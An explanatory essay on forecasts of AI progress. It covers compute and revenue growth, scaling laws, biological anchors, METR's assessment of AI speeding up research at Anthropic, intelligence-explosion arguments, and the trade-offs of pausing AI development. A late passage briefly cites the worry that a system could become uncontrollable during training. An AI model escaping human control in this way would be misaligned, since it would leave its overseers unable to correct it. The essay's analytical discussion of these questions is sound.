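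Revenue from AI might pay for some of the growth in computing capacity. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August 2026. If it tripled every year from there, it would pass $2.8 trillion in August 2029, about as much as the whole industry would be investing that year on the 1.7-fold path. Three more years of tripling would bring it close to the size of the world economy. You and Bye don't offer this as a forecast, but use it to show that within about six years either the growth slows or AI has reshaped the economy. Growth already shows faint signs of slowing, since revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again.

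Past forecasts of a slowdown are a reason to be cautious about new ones. In 2022, researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, expected growth in computing power to slow and AI researchers to turn to other approaches, including ones built for specific applications. Training compute instead kept growing about fivefold a year. However, the argument about 2030 rests on much larger sums of money, and growth that would take a sizeable share of world output must eventually stop.

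The inference from slower hardware growth to slower AI progress is weaker. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the most careful version of it, using METR's time horizons. In the paper's model, an AI's time horizon depends on its effective compute, which a compute slowdown affects through both training runs and the experiments that improve algorithms. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

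Under OpenAI's own spending projections, its compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require falls in the slow period.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the model by comparing large and small versions of two open model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within a family the training methods are nearly the same, so differences in ability come mostly from compute. Time horizon rose fairly steadily with compute, at a similar rate in both families. The researchers don't consider evidence from two families decisive. The gains also levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute before the researchers corrected for how efficiently developers had trained the larger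 models.

Events since 2024 fit the model less well. Wiblin reports that time horizons doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months afterwards. The growth of compute didn't speed up to match. OpenAI's stock of chips grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and growth in the industry's new capacity fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold. New ways of training models to reason and act as agents presumably caused the faster doubling. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) raises the possibility that such training was a one-time boost, in which case time horizons could go back to tracking compute. It also predicts that limits on compute will slow the growth of time horizons only "somewhat", with more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss.

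The model also assumes that AI won't speed up research on a fixed stock of chips. If it does so before 2030, a hardware slowdown will matter much less. If it doesn't, growth will probably slow after 2030, but it won't stop. Even with flat budgets, companies would keep adding chips for years, and each generation would be better than the last.

### What more compute buys

Scaling laws give the most exact answer, though only for predicting text. In their 2022 study, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to several hundred training runs:

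prediction error ≈ 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of word fragments in the training text. The 1.69 is the error caused by the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. The other two terms are the avoidable error, which comes to 0.17 for a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments. Making both N and D ten times larger takes a hundred times the compute, or three years of growth at the present pace, and halves the avoidable error to 0.08. Later researchers have revised the constants, but the returns still diminish in the same way.

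The formula also shows why data could run short. Under Hoffmann's rule of about 20 fragments per parameter, the training run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations that chipmakers might support in 2030 would need about 1,700 trillion fragments. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web held 500 trillion words and would grow by half by 2030. That would be 750 trillion words, or roughly 1,000 trillion fragments, and much of it would be useless for training. Images, video, repeated passages and artificial text can fill some of the gap.

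People value text prediction for what it lets a model do, so Epoch AI also tracks ability directly. Any single benchmark is useful for only a couple of years, because in that time models go from failing nearly all of it to passing nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's December 2025 paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* describes the statistical method. It resembles a chess rating, which can compare two players who have never met if they have opponents in common. The software gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, choosing the values that best fit all the results.

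The best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that ability have gained about 6 points a year. With training compute growing fivefold a year, each tenfold increase has accompanied a gain of about 9 points for models without reasoning and 20 for the frontier as a whole. A better method can evidently double the gain from the same increase in compute. A forecast based on hardware alone could therefore be too early or too late, because nobody can predict when the next such method will arrive.

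The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can't show when AI will reach human level either, because no score on it corresponds to a skilled person. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though the six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest ECI scores of any model. Scores are rising by 14 points a year, but it isn't clear how many more points a model would need to meet that standard.

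More compute also lets people run more AI, which may matter as much as making it cleverer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year. If spending on chips also grows 1.7 times a year, the amount of work it can buy at that level grows roughly 9 to 17 times a year. A model that is too expensive for all but a few uses when it first matches human experts could be doing the work of millions of people within a few years. So far customers have used all the computing capacity the industry can supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that demand was growing much faster than capacity.

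### Comparing computers with brains

Before there were capability indexes, forecasters who wanted a date needed some other estimate of how much compute human-level AI would take. The obvious example of a human-level system is a human. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, worked this idea into a long draft report that became known as "biological anchors". She wanted to date transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method went roughly as follows:

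1. Estimate the brain's computing power. She used about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same figure Erdil uses.
2. Estimate how much compute it would take to train a comparable AI. The lowest estimate starts from what one brain does between birth and adulthood, which is 10¹⁵ operations a second for about a billion seconds, or 10²⁴. The highest counts the nervous systems of all our ancestors over the course of evolution, at about 10⁴¹. In between, she took a neural network that does about as much calculation per second as a brain and used scaling laws to work out its training.
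3. Give each estimate a weight according to how plausible it is.
4. Forecast algorithms, chip prices and budgets, and find the year in which someone could afford the training.

The resulting median was about 2050. Two years later Cotra moved her own median to about 2040, partly because she now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to start the transformation. In a discussion with Kokotajlo and Erdil in late 2023, she gave a median of about 13 years for AI that could do nearly all remote jobs.

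Training Grok 4 took about 500 times her lowest estimate, which is the compute a brain uses in growing up, and didn't produce a human-level AI. Her highest estimate is about 100 trillion times the compute used for Grok 4. Developers would reach it in about 20 years if training compute grew fivefold a year, or in more than 80 if the only growth came from cheaper chips. Because the range is so wide, the date depends mostly on the weights in the third step, which are a matter of judgement.

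Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, objected in 2021 that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs tells us almost nothing about the amount the other needs. He noted that Hans Moravec had used a brain comparison in 1988 to predict human-level machines by about 2010. Computers reached roughly the power Moravec had in mind, but nobody knew how to program them to think. A defender of the method can reply that, though never meant to find the exact year, it gave a reason to take seriously the possibility of human-level AI this century when many people thought it was hundreds of years off. The defender can add that evolution provides at least a soft upper limit on how much blind search the problem could need.

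Most forecasters have since replaced the brain with a measurable quantity, such as time horizons, but kept the rest of Cotra's structure. According to Sarma and colleagues, the central estimates of compute-based models now fall in the 2030s. They want independent researchers to test these models' assumptions as rigorously as climate scientists test those of climate models, because governments and investors have begun to act on the results.

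## Whether AI can speed up its own development

A chip shortage would matter much less if AI could keep improving AI with the chips companies already have. Forecasters use the term "software-only intelligence explosion" for progress that keeps accelerating on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks one will probably happen within about three years, while Ege Erdil thinks it probably won't, and Erdil considers this their main disagreement.

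### The feedback loop

Suppose AI does all the research at a company that has stopped buying chips. The AI researchers find a way for a model to do the same work with half the computation. The same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers, who look for the next improvement. But they have already used up the easiest ideas, so the next gain takes more work, and they have no more chips for experiments than before.

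Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Say the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, and each further doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last. The workforce has doubled in the meantime, so the second doubling takes

12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months

and the third takes less than seven. If each doubling takes 2.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19, so progress slows down even though AI is doing all the research. In this simple version, the loop accelerates as long as the work per doubling rises less than twofold each time.

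The need for experiments makes the condition stricter. Suppose researchers and experiment compute matter equally, which economists often write as

speed of research ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Doubling the labour on the same chips then makes research only 1.41 times faster. If ideas get 1.5 times harder, the second doubling takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 1.41, or nearly 13 months, and the loop no longer accelerates.

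Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. It found that software has probably improved faster, which would make the loop strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty. The first AI able to do all AI research might then lead to dramatically more advanced systems within months. Forethought recognises that the fixed supply of compute for experiments and the time it takes to train each new model are major obstacles. The historical data can't fully show how serious the shortage of compute would be, because experiment compute was also growing quickly then and probably contributed to the software gains.

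### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence on whether AI has started to speed up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a team at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, but it did get free use of Anthropic's models.

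Its main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR also used other evidence in judging overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks. The team wasn't unanimous, and it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

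When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later jump. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would mean the companies' scores aren't directly comparable.

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. At Anthropic, AI still mostly helps people do research and can't yet make very significant contributions of its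 own to the most important parts of training, though staff described "signs of life".

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. If correct, this is probably the most important finding for the intelligence explosion, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's team found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show competitors how to go faster.

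METR disclosed two more reasons for caution. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of the team also received a job offer from Anthropic during the work and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's contribution.

Anthropic had given the public a lower figure in August, when it wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version of the same report, where one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, by METR's calculation. Under Anthropic's safety policy, a factor of two is a warning threshold if AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk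 of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

### Rival explanations

The timing of the jump suggests a cause other than AI doing research. In a comment added to the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's report, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models had a similar jump in 2024. Their scores began rising about twice as fast when the company introduced large-scale training in reasoning. Nobody credited coding agents with that jump, because agents weren't good enough then. Anthropic's models had no such jump in 2024 but had one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later.

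This would also explain why the speed-up falls to 1.4 when METR counts the whole industry, since OpenAI's jump had already raised the industry's earlier rate. It fits METR's belief that other factors mattered in late 2025, too. It is harder to reconcile with what some of the staff told METR about 2026, though their accounts can't show how much of the gain came from AI.

The choice of models also affects the slope. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots METR's graph and finds that a one-time jump from Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a rate 1.63 times the old one, fits quite well. dprkay accepts METR's argument against a jump with no lasting change in the rate. But if part of the rise came from training a bigger model, the lasting acceleration is smaller than 1.9.

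### From faster progress to faster researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, argues that even a doubling of progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. She had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

The first concerns software's share of progress, s, with training compute supplying the rest. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to become x times as fast to double the total, where

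(1 − s) + s·x = 2, so x = 1 + 1/s

If software supplies two thirds of progress, x is 2.5, and if it supplies half, x is 3.

Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and only labour increases, software progress speeds up by the square root of the increase in labour, as in the formula above. Making progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 6 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra uses a wider range of 4 to 9 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

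The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. After a year at double speed, researchers have used up about two years' worth of ideas, but the company's human staff has grown no faster than usual, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore settles on an uplift of about 10, with a wide margin of error, which she describes as every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Employing ten times as many people would achieve less because they would have to coordinate.

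Her figure depends heavily on which of METR's estimates she uses. The table repeats the first two steps for three cases, leaving out the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

| Case | Overall speed-up due to AI | Faster software progress needed | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress doubles, all because of AI | 2.0 | 2.5–3 times | 6–9 |
| 80% of the 1.9 estimate for Anthropic | 1.7 | 2.1–2.4 times | 4–6 |
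| 80% of the 1.4 estimate for all developers | 1.3 | 1.5–1.6 times | 2–3 |

Even in the lowest case, AI has at least doubled researchers' effective speed. Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in October, when they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. But they gave these estimates through emoji reactions to informal Slack polls, and METR treats them as very loose evidence.

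### Other measures of uplift

Anthropic also reported, in *When AI builds itself*, that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if a line of code were still worth as much as before, then under standard economic assumptions coding agents alone would have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. This is his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

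The measure has since become harder to interpret. By the third quarter, code contributed per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026), which reports on a securities filing. The capability of Anthropic's models plainly didn't improve several times faster in the third quarter than in the second. Engineers may be producing a lot of code that matters little to research, or something else, such as the supply of chips, may be limiting how much the code helps.

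A more direct measure is the share of research that AI leads. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Benjamin Todd extended this trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. Anthropic's estimate relies on ratings from its own models. Todd's extrapolation uses only six months of growth and assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones.

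METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's employee survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Employees may also mistake the relief of less tedious work for a gain in speed.

Experiments, by contrast, probably understate the speedup. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on programmers' real tasks and found that AI made the programmers only about 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR (2026) considers this a probable lower bound. Some programmers now refuse to work without AI, and others hold back the tasks on which it would help them most, so the experiment misses many of the people and tasks with the largest gains. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off some participants.

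### The AI Futures Project's August model

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project adopted a new method of forecasting when the Automated Coder will arrive, based on estimates like these of uplift in coding. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. The simplest version of the method assumes that the gain, which is the uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate.

Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, had the gain double every five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes

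log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings

and 4.25 × 5 is about 21 months, which leads to mid-2028.

His inputs were a compromise between conflicting sources. Anthropic's staff had reported an average uplift of 4 in April, up from 1.25 seven months earlier, which implies that the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the newest model at the time, was unusually far above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo considered 1.04, the bottom of METR's range, roughly the lowest believable uplift. The table shows how the date changes with these inputs.

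| Uplift in August 2026 | Time for the gain to double | Time to reach an uplift of 20 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 21 months | Mid-2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 9 months | May 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 months | Spring 2030 |

Accepting what the employees report makes the date a year earlier. Starting from the lowest plausible uplift makes it only two years later, because repeated doubling soon makes up for a small start. The assumption that the growth rate stays constant matters more than anything in the table, and the group bases it only on its own judgement and a few months of surveys. The target matters less, since raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the group's full model, adds less than four months.

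The full model also accounts for AI speeding up its own development, for limits on chips, and for the time needed to train each new model. Kokotajlo found it striking that two other methods, one based on revenue and the other on time horizons, gave nearly the same date.

### The November revision

Based on METR's report, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Their August model had given this pace less than a 4 percent chance. They then used several new methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

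| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

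The five dates are close together, but they aren't independent, because each method relies on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff report about themselves. An error in either source would shift several dates at once. All but the last method also leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates would be too late if their other assumptions are right.

The February 2027 date is the weakest. The group based it only on simulations in which AI had reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November. These are few and unusual, and in them AI already tends to be very good at choosing experiments. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later.

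Lifland and colleagues couldn't firmly establish why their model had been so far off. METR's benchmark estimate may also be partly at fault, as noisy measurements often are when they give a result that a forecaster thought very unlikely. The estimate could have come out anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. A reader who trusts neither the model nor METR completely should probably settle on a speed-up somewhat below 1.7.

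METR's finding surprised people outside the group too. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose formula for software progress appears below, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly, because he had already taken the companies' warnings seriously.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil on the odds

Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed the intelligence explosion with Patel in late November. Erdil describes it as AI making perhaps ten years of progress in six months by using a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data much more efficiently. He gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent.

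Erdil's estimate has risen substantially from the 10 percent he gave in April 2025 for a whole decade. He still finds the evidence too weak for high confidence that the loop would produce many tenfold improvements before stopping.

Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will do all AI research by the end of 2027. He thinks progress would then probably accelerate a lot, and he expects today's weaknesses, such as how much data a model needs to learn something, to disappear fairly quickly. Erdil could accept the 2027 forecast without accepting the other two claims.

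Tom Davidson, who studies the feedback loop at Forethought, separates the claims in the same way. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did before, but he has raised his estimate of an explosion afterwards only moderately. He breaks the loop into three stages:

1. **More capable AI supplies more research labour.** This link looks much stronger than he thought, because a moderate rise in capability produced a large rise in labour.
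2. **More labour produces more effective research.** He has changed his mind only slightly here, since a shortage of compute could still appear later.
3. **More effective research produces more capable AI.** This looks a little stronger, because some of the recent gains came more easily than he expected.

Erdil and Kokotajlo differ most on the second stage. Some economists have argued that experiments limit research so tightly that extra labour barely helps. Davidson thinks METR's result rules that out. If waiting for experiments had taken up half the research time, for instance, unlimited labour could only have doubled the pace of software progress, and by Cotra's arithmetic the pace has already more than doubled. Experiments could still limit progress later.

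Some improvements may also depend on scale. If a new algorithm only works in models larger than anyone has trained, a company with a fixed stock of chips can't find it by running more small experiments. Davidson thinks this could make progress much slower than the simple loop implies, but METR didn't predict any bottleneck, which counts against his view.

### How much of the speed-up came from chips

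Davidson assumes that the extra progress came from labour and that experiment compute grew no faster than usual. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts this. If AI makes researchers several times more productive, they have many more ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but companies use separate compute for experiments.

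He uses Greenblatt's formula:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Suppose both inputs triple. Software progress also triples, and labour accounts for 55 percent of the increase on a logarithmic scale. If METR is right that 80 percent of the acceleration traces back to AI, the part due to AI's labour is only

0.55 × 80 percent = 44 percent

Most of the rest of that 80 percent comes from the chips the company moved to keep up. Cotra's inferred uplift would also shrink. If compute grew in step, researchers would need to be only 2.5 to 3 times as productive, instead of 6 to 9 times, to make software progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast (before allowing for ideas getting harder to find).

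This is good support for Erdil's position. Anthropic can take chips from other uses for a while, but in a software-only explosion there are no more chips to take. The fast progress of 2026 would then be a poor guide to what AI can do on a fixed stock of chips. METR could also be right that there is no obvious bottleneck, but this wouldn't help Kokotajlo's case if experiments will have enough compute only because Anthropic can keep adding it.

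Tadepalli infers the extra experiment compute from Anthropic's incentives, but chips are scarce, and any that the company gives to researchers can't serve customers or train the next model. Anthropic may therefore have increased experiment compute by much less than his calculation assumes, in which case AI's labour accounts for more of the progress.

### Measurements that would separate them

Anthropic could narrow this dispute by publishing how much compute it has used for experiments each quarter since 2024. If that amount grew no faster after October 2025 than before, Tadepalli's explanation would be wrong and Kokotajlo's case would be stronger. If it grew several times faster, most of Erdil's doubts about a fixed stock of chips would remain.

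Better still, a company could run an experiment, giving similar research teams the same AI but different amounts of compute and measuring how quickly each team improved a model. Under the square-root formula, a team with a quarter of the chips would work at half the speed. It would work at closer to a quarter of the speed if chips are a hard limit, and at well over half if AI can find ways around the shortage. Repeating the experiment with each new generation of AI would show whether the limit is getting tighter or looser.

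METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a first step towards experiments of this kind. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for refining a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Everyone had an AI, so nobody had a reason to refuse to take part, and everyone did the same task, so participants couldn't hold back the tasks where AI helps most.

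The pilot had a single task, and a computer can check the result by timing the script. Much research is harder to check automatically, so Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also tested publicly available models on work that takes judgement. They asked models to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

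The score of zero counts against predictions of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, because designing a good test is close to what AI researchers do when they decide what to try next. But the companies have better models than the ones METR could test, and scores can rise quickly from zero. If models released in the first half of 2027 still produce no useful tests, the AI Futures Project's date will look much too early.

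The pace of future progress will also help show what caused Anthropic's jump. If the cause was reasoning training, as nostalgebraist suspects, scores should keep rising at about the present rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is driving the progress, each better model should speed up development of the next, and the rate should keep increasing. METR's October estimate covers only one year at the new pace, which is too short to tell whether the rate is steady or still increasing.

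## What a slowdown would gain and cost

People who agree on a date for human-level AI can still disagree about whether to slow down. A delay gives researchers more time to make AI safe, but it also postpones any cures that AI might find, and rivals may use the time to catch up. Some people think a delay could also make AI more dangerous once development resumes.

### Chips that pile up during a pause

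If governments banned larger training runs for three years while chipmakers carried on as before, developers would have far more computing power at the end of the ban than at the start, and could use it all at once. Researchers call this reserve a hardware overhang. Its size depends on what the ban does not restrict. The table uses Epoch AI's growth rates for chips and assumes that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result threefold a year.

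| What continues during a three-year ban | Jump in effective compute when it ends |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the ban also covers chips and research | None |
| Chips get cheaper, but training budgets stay the same | 3.3-fold |
| The world's stock of AI chips grows | 18-fold |
| The stock of chips grows and algorithms improve | About 470-fold |

Without a ban, effective compute would have grown about 1,000-fold in those three years at Genewein and colleagues' rate. Even the largest jump in the table therefore leaves AI less advanced than it would have been, but developers might make that jump within months. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* explains that a sudden jump could be worse than steady growth because safety researchers would have less time to study each new generation of models, and everyone else would have less time to get used to it.

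AI Impacts looked for similar jumps in several hundred graphs of other technologies and found only one close match. The land speed record hardly rose between 1939 and 1963, then shot up for two years once drivers could get jet engines, which aircraft makers had kept improving in the meantime. But racing drivers were never an important market for jet engines, whereas AI companies buy a large share of the most advanced chips. If AI companies had to stop their largest projects, chipmakers would presumably sell less and invest less.

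The forum post *Against “argument from overhang risk”* extends this argument to research and staff, since a pause would also discourage people from investing in the field or choosing a career in it. A commenter on the post replies that companies would still want chips to run the models they already have. That reply is stronger now than in 2023 because chips have become so scarce.

Even if there is a real overhang, a pause is harmful only if developers catch up very quickly afterward. Suppose that without a pause, safety researchers would have two years to work with nearly superhuman models. If developers instead pause for three years and then catch up in 18 months, the researchers lose six months with the strongest models and gain three years with weaker ones. This is a bad trade only if they can learn very little from the weaker ones.

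Governments can also design a pause to avoid the jump. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that the jump happens only if limits end suddenly, and suggests a ceiling on training compute that rises gradually. Governments could restrict chip production too, since a company can't quickly make up for a factory that opens five years late.

Some opponents of a pause fear the opposite, that development would never recover. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause would frighten off the investors who fund today's rapid progress, and that restarting would be difficult. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a very long stop is unlikely, because people won't forget about something so valuable. Some rules do tend to remain after a temporary ban ends. Biologists, for example, halted experiments with recombinant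 DNA in 1974 and resumed them a year later under strict guidelines. But if investors and engineers leave the field during a pause, developers can't make a sudden jump when it ends, so a critic can't expect both outcomes.

### The price of a year

About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes. That is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of everyone alive. If advanced AI would prevent nearly all of those deaths, a year's delay costs 0.75 percent of people their lives. It saves everyone if the extra year prevents a catastrophe. The year therefore breaks even when

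fall in the risk of catastrophe = 0.75 percentage points

This calculation makes several assumptions:

- **AI ends most deaths as soon as it arrives.** If it prevents only half of them, the year has to cut the risk by only about 0.4 points.
- **The catastrophe kills everyone.** If it kills half of humanity, the year has to cut the risk by 1.5 points.
- **Every death counts equally, whether the person is 8 or 88.** This is reasonable if AI would give both of them centuries more. If it would give them only a normal old age, the 88-year-old loses much less by waiting, and the threshold falls.
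- **Only people now alive count.**

Whether a year can achieve this depends on how large the risk is to begin with.

| Risk of catastrophe without a delay | Share of that risk a year has to remove |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5% |
| 20% | About 4% |
| 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 75% |
| 0.5% | Impossible |

Someone who sees a 50% chance of disaster should therefore accept a delay that helps even slightly, while someone who puts the risk at half a percent should never accept one on these grounds. Andreessen's claim that any slowdown leads to deaths can be true in both cases, so it doesn't settle whether to accept a delay.

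### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model people choose between launching it now and never launching it. They have 40 years left to live on average without it, and 1,400 years if it succeeds and keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching raises their life expectancy if

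(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97 percent.

People can also launch it later, so his next model has safety work reduce the risk every year while people go on dying. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate afterwards, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and each year of work removes a tenth of what remains. The answer then depends enormously on the death rate.

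| Yearly loss while waiting | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, Bostrom's death rate | 19% | 8 months |
| 0.75%, today's actual death rate | 6% | 11 years |
| 0.1%, other threats to humanity's survival | 0.9% | 29 years |

Bostrom gets 2.5 percent by dividing one by the 40 years that an average person has left to live. That rate is reasonable over a lifetime, but it overstates deaths in the first years of a delay by more than a factor of three, because most people are still far from old age. The launch dates he derives from it are therefore too early in cases like this one. The 11-year figure is somewhat too high, since people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

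He divides the wait into the time before developers have a system capable of superintelligence and the time from then until they deploy it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after such a system exists, because researchers can test the system itself and use it to help with their work. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point ("swift to harbor") and then pausing ("slow to berth"), usually for months or a few years.

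Pausing between building a system and launching it works only if the system is safe in the meantime. In Bostrom's models the danger comes at launch, but Christiano fears that a system could become uncontrollable during training. If he is right, developers have to pause before they build a system that capable, when safety research is slower.

LessWrong commenters on *Optimal timing for superintelligence* objected that people also care whether their children and humanity survive. One argued that a small group with obedient AI could make life worse than death for everyone else, and another argued that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom answered that he was working out what one moral view implies and wouldn't endorse it as the whole truth. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer.

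### Future generations

The last row of the table shows how much the answer changes when people who aren't yet born count too. A year's delay would do them very little harm, since nearly all of them would still live after superintelligence arrives, whereas a catastrophe would prevent them from ever living. The main drawback of waiting is then the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered disease, destroys humanity first. If that chance is 0.1 percent a year (an illustration, since nobody knows the true figure), a year's delay breaks even when it cuts the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.75.

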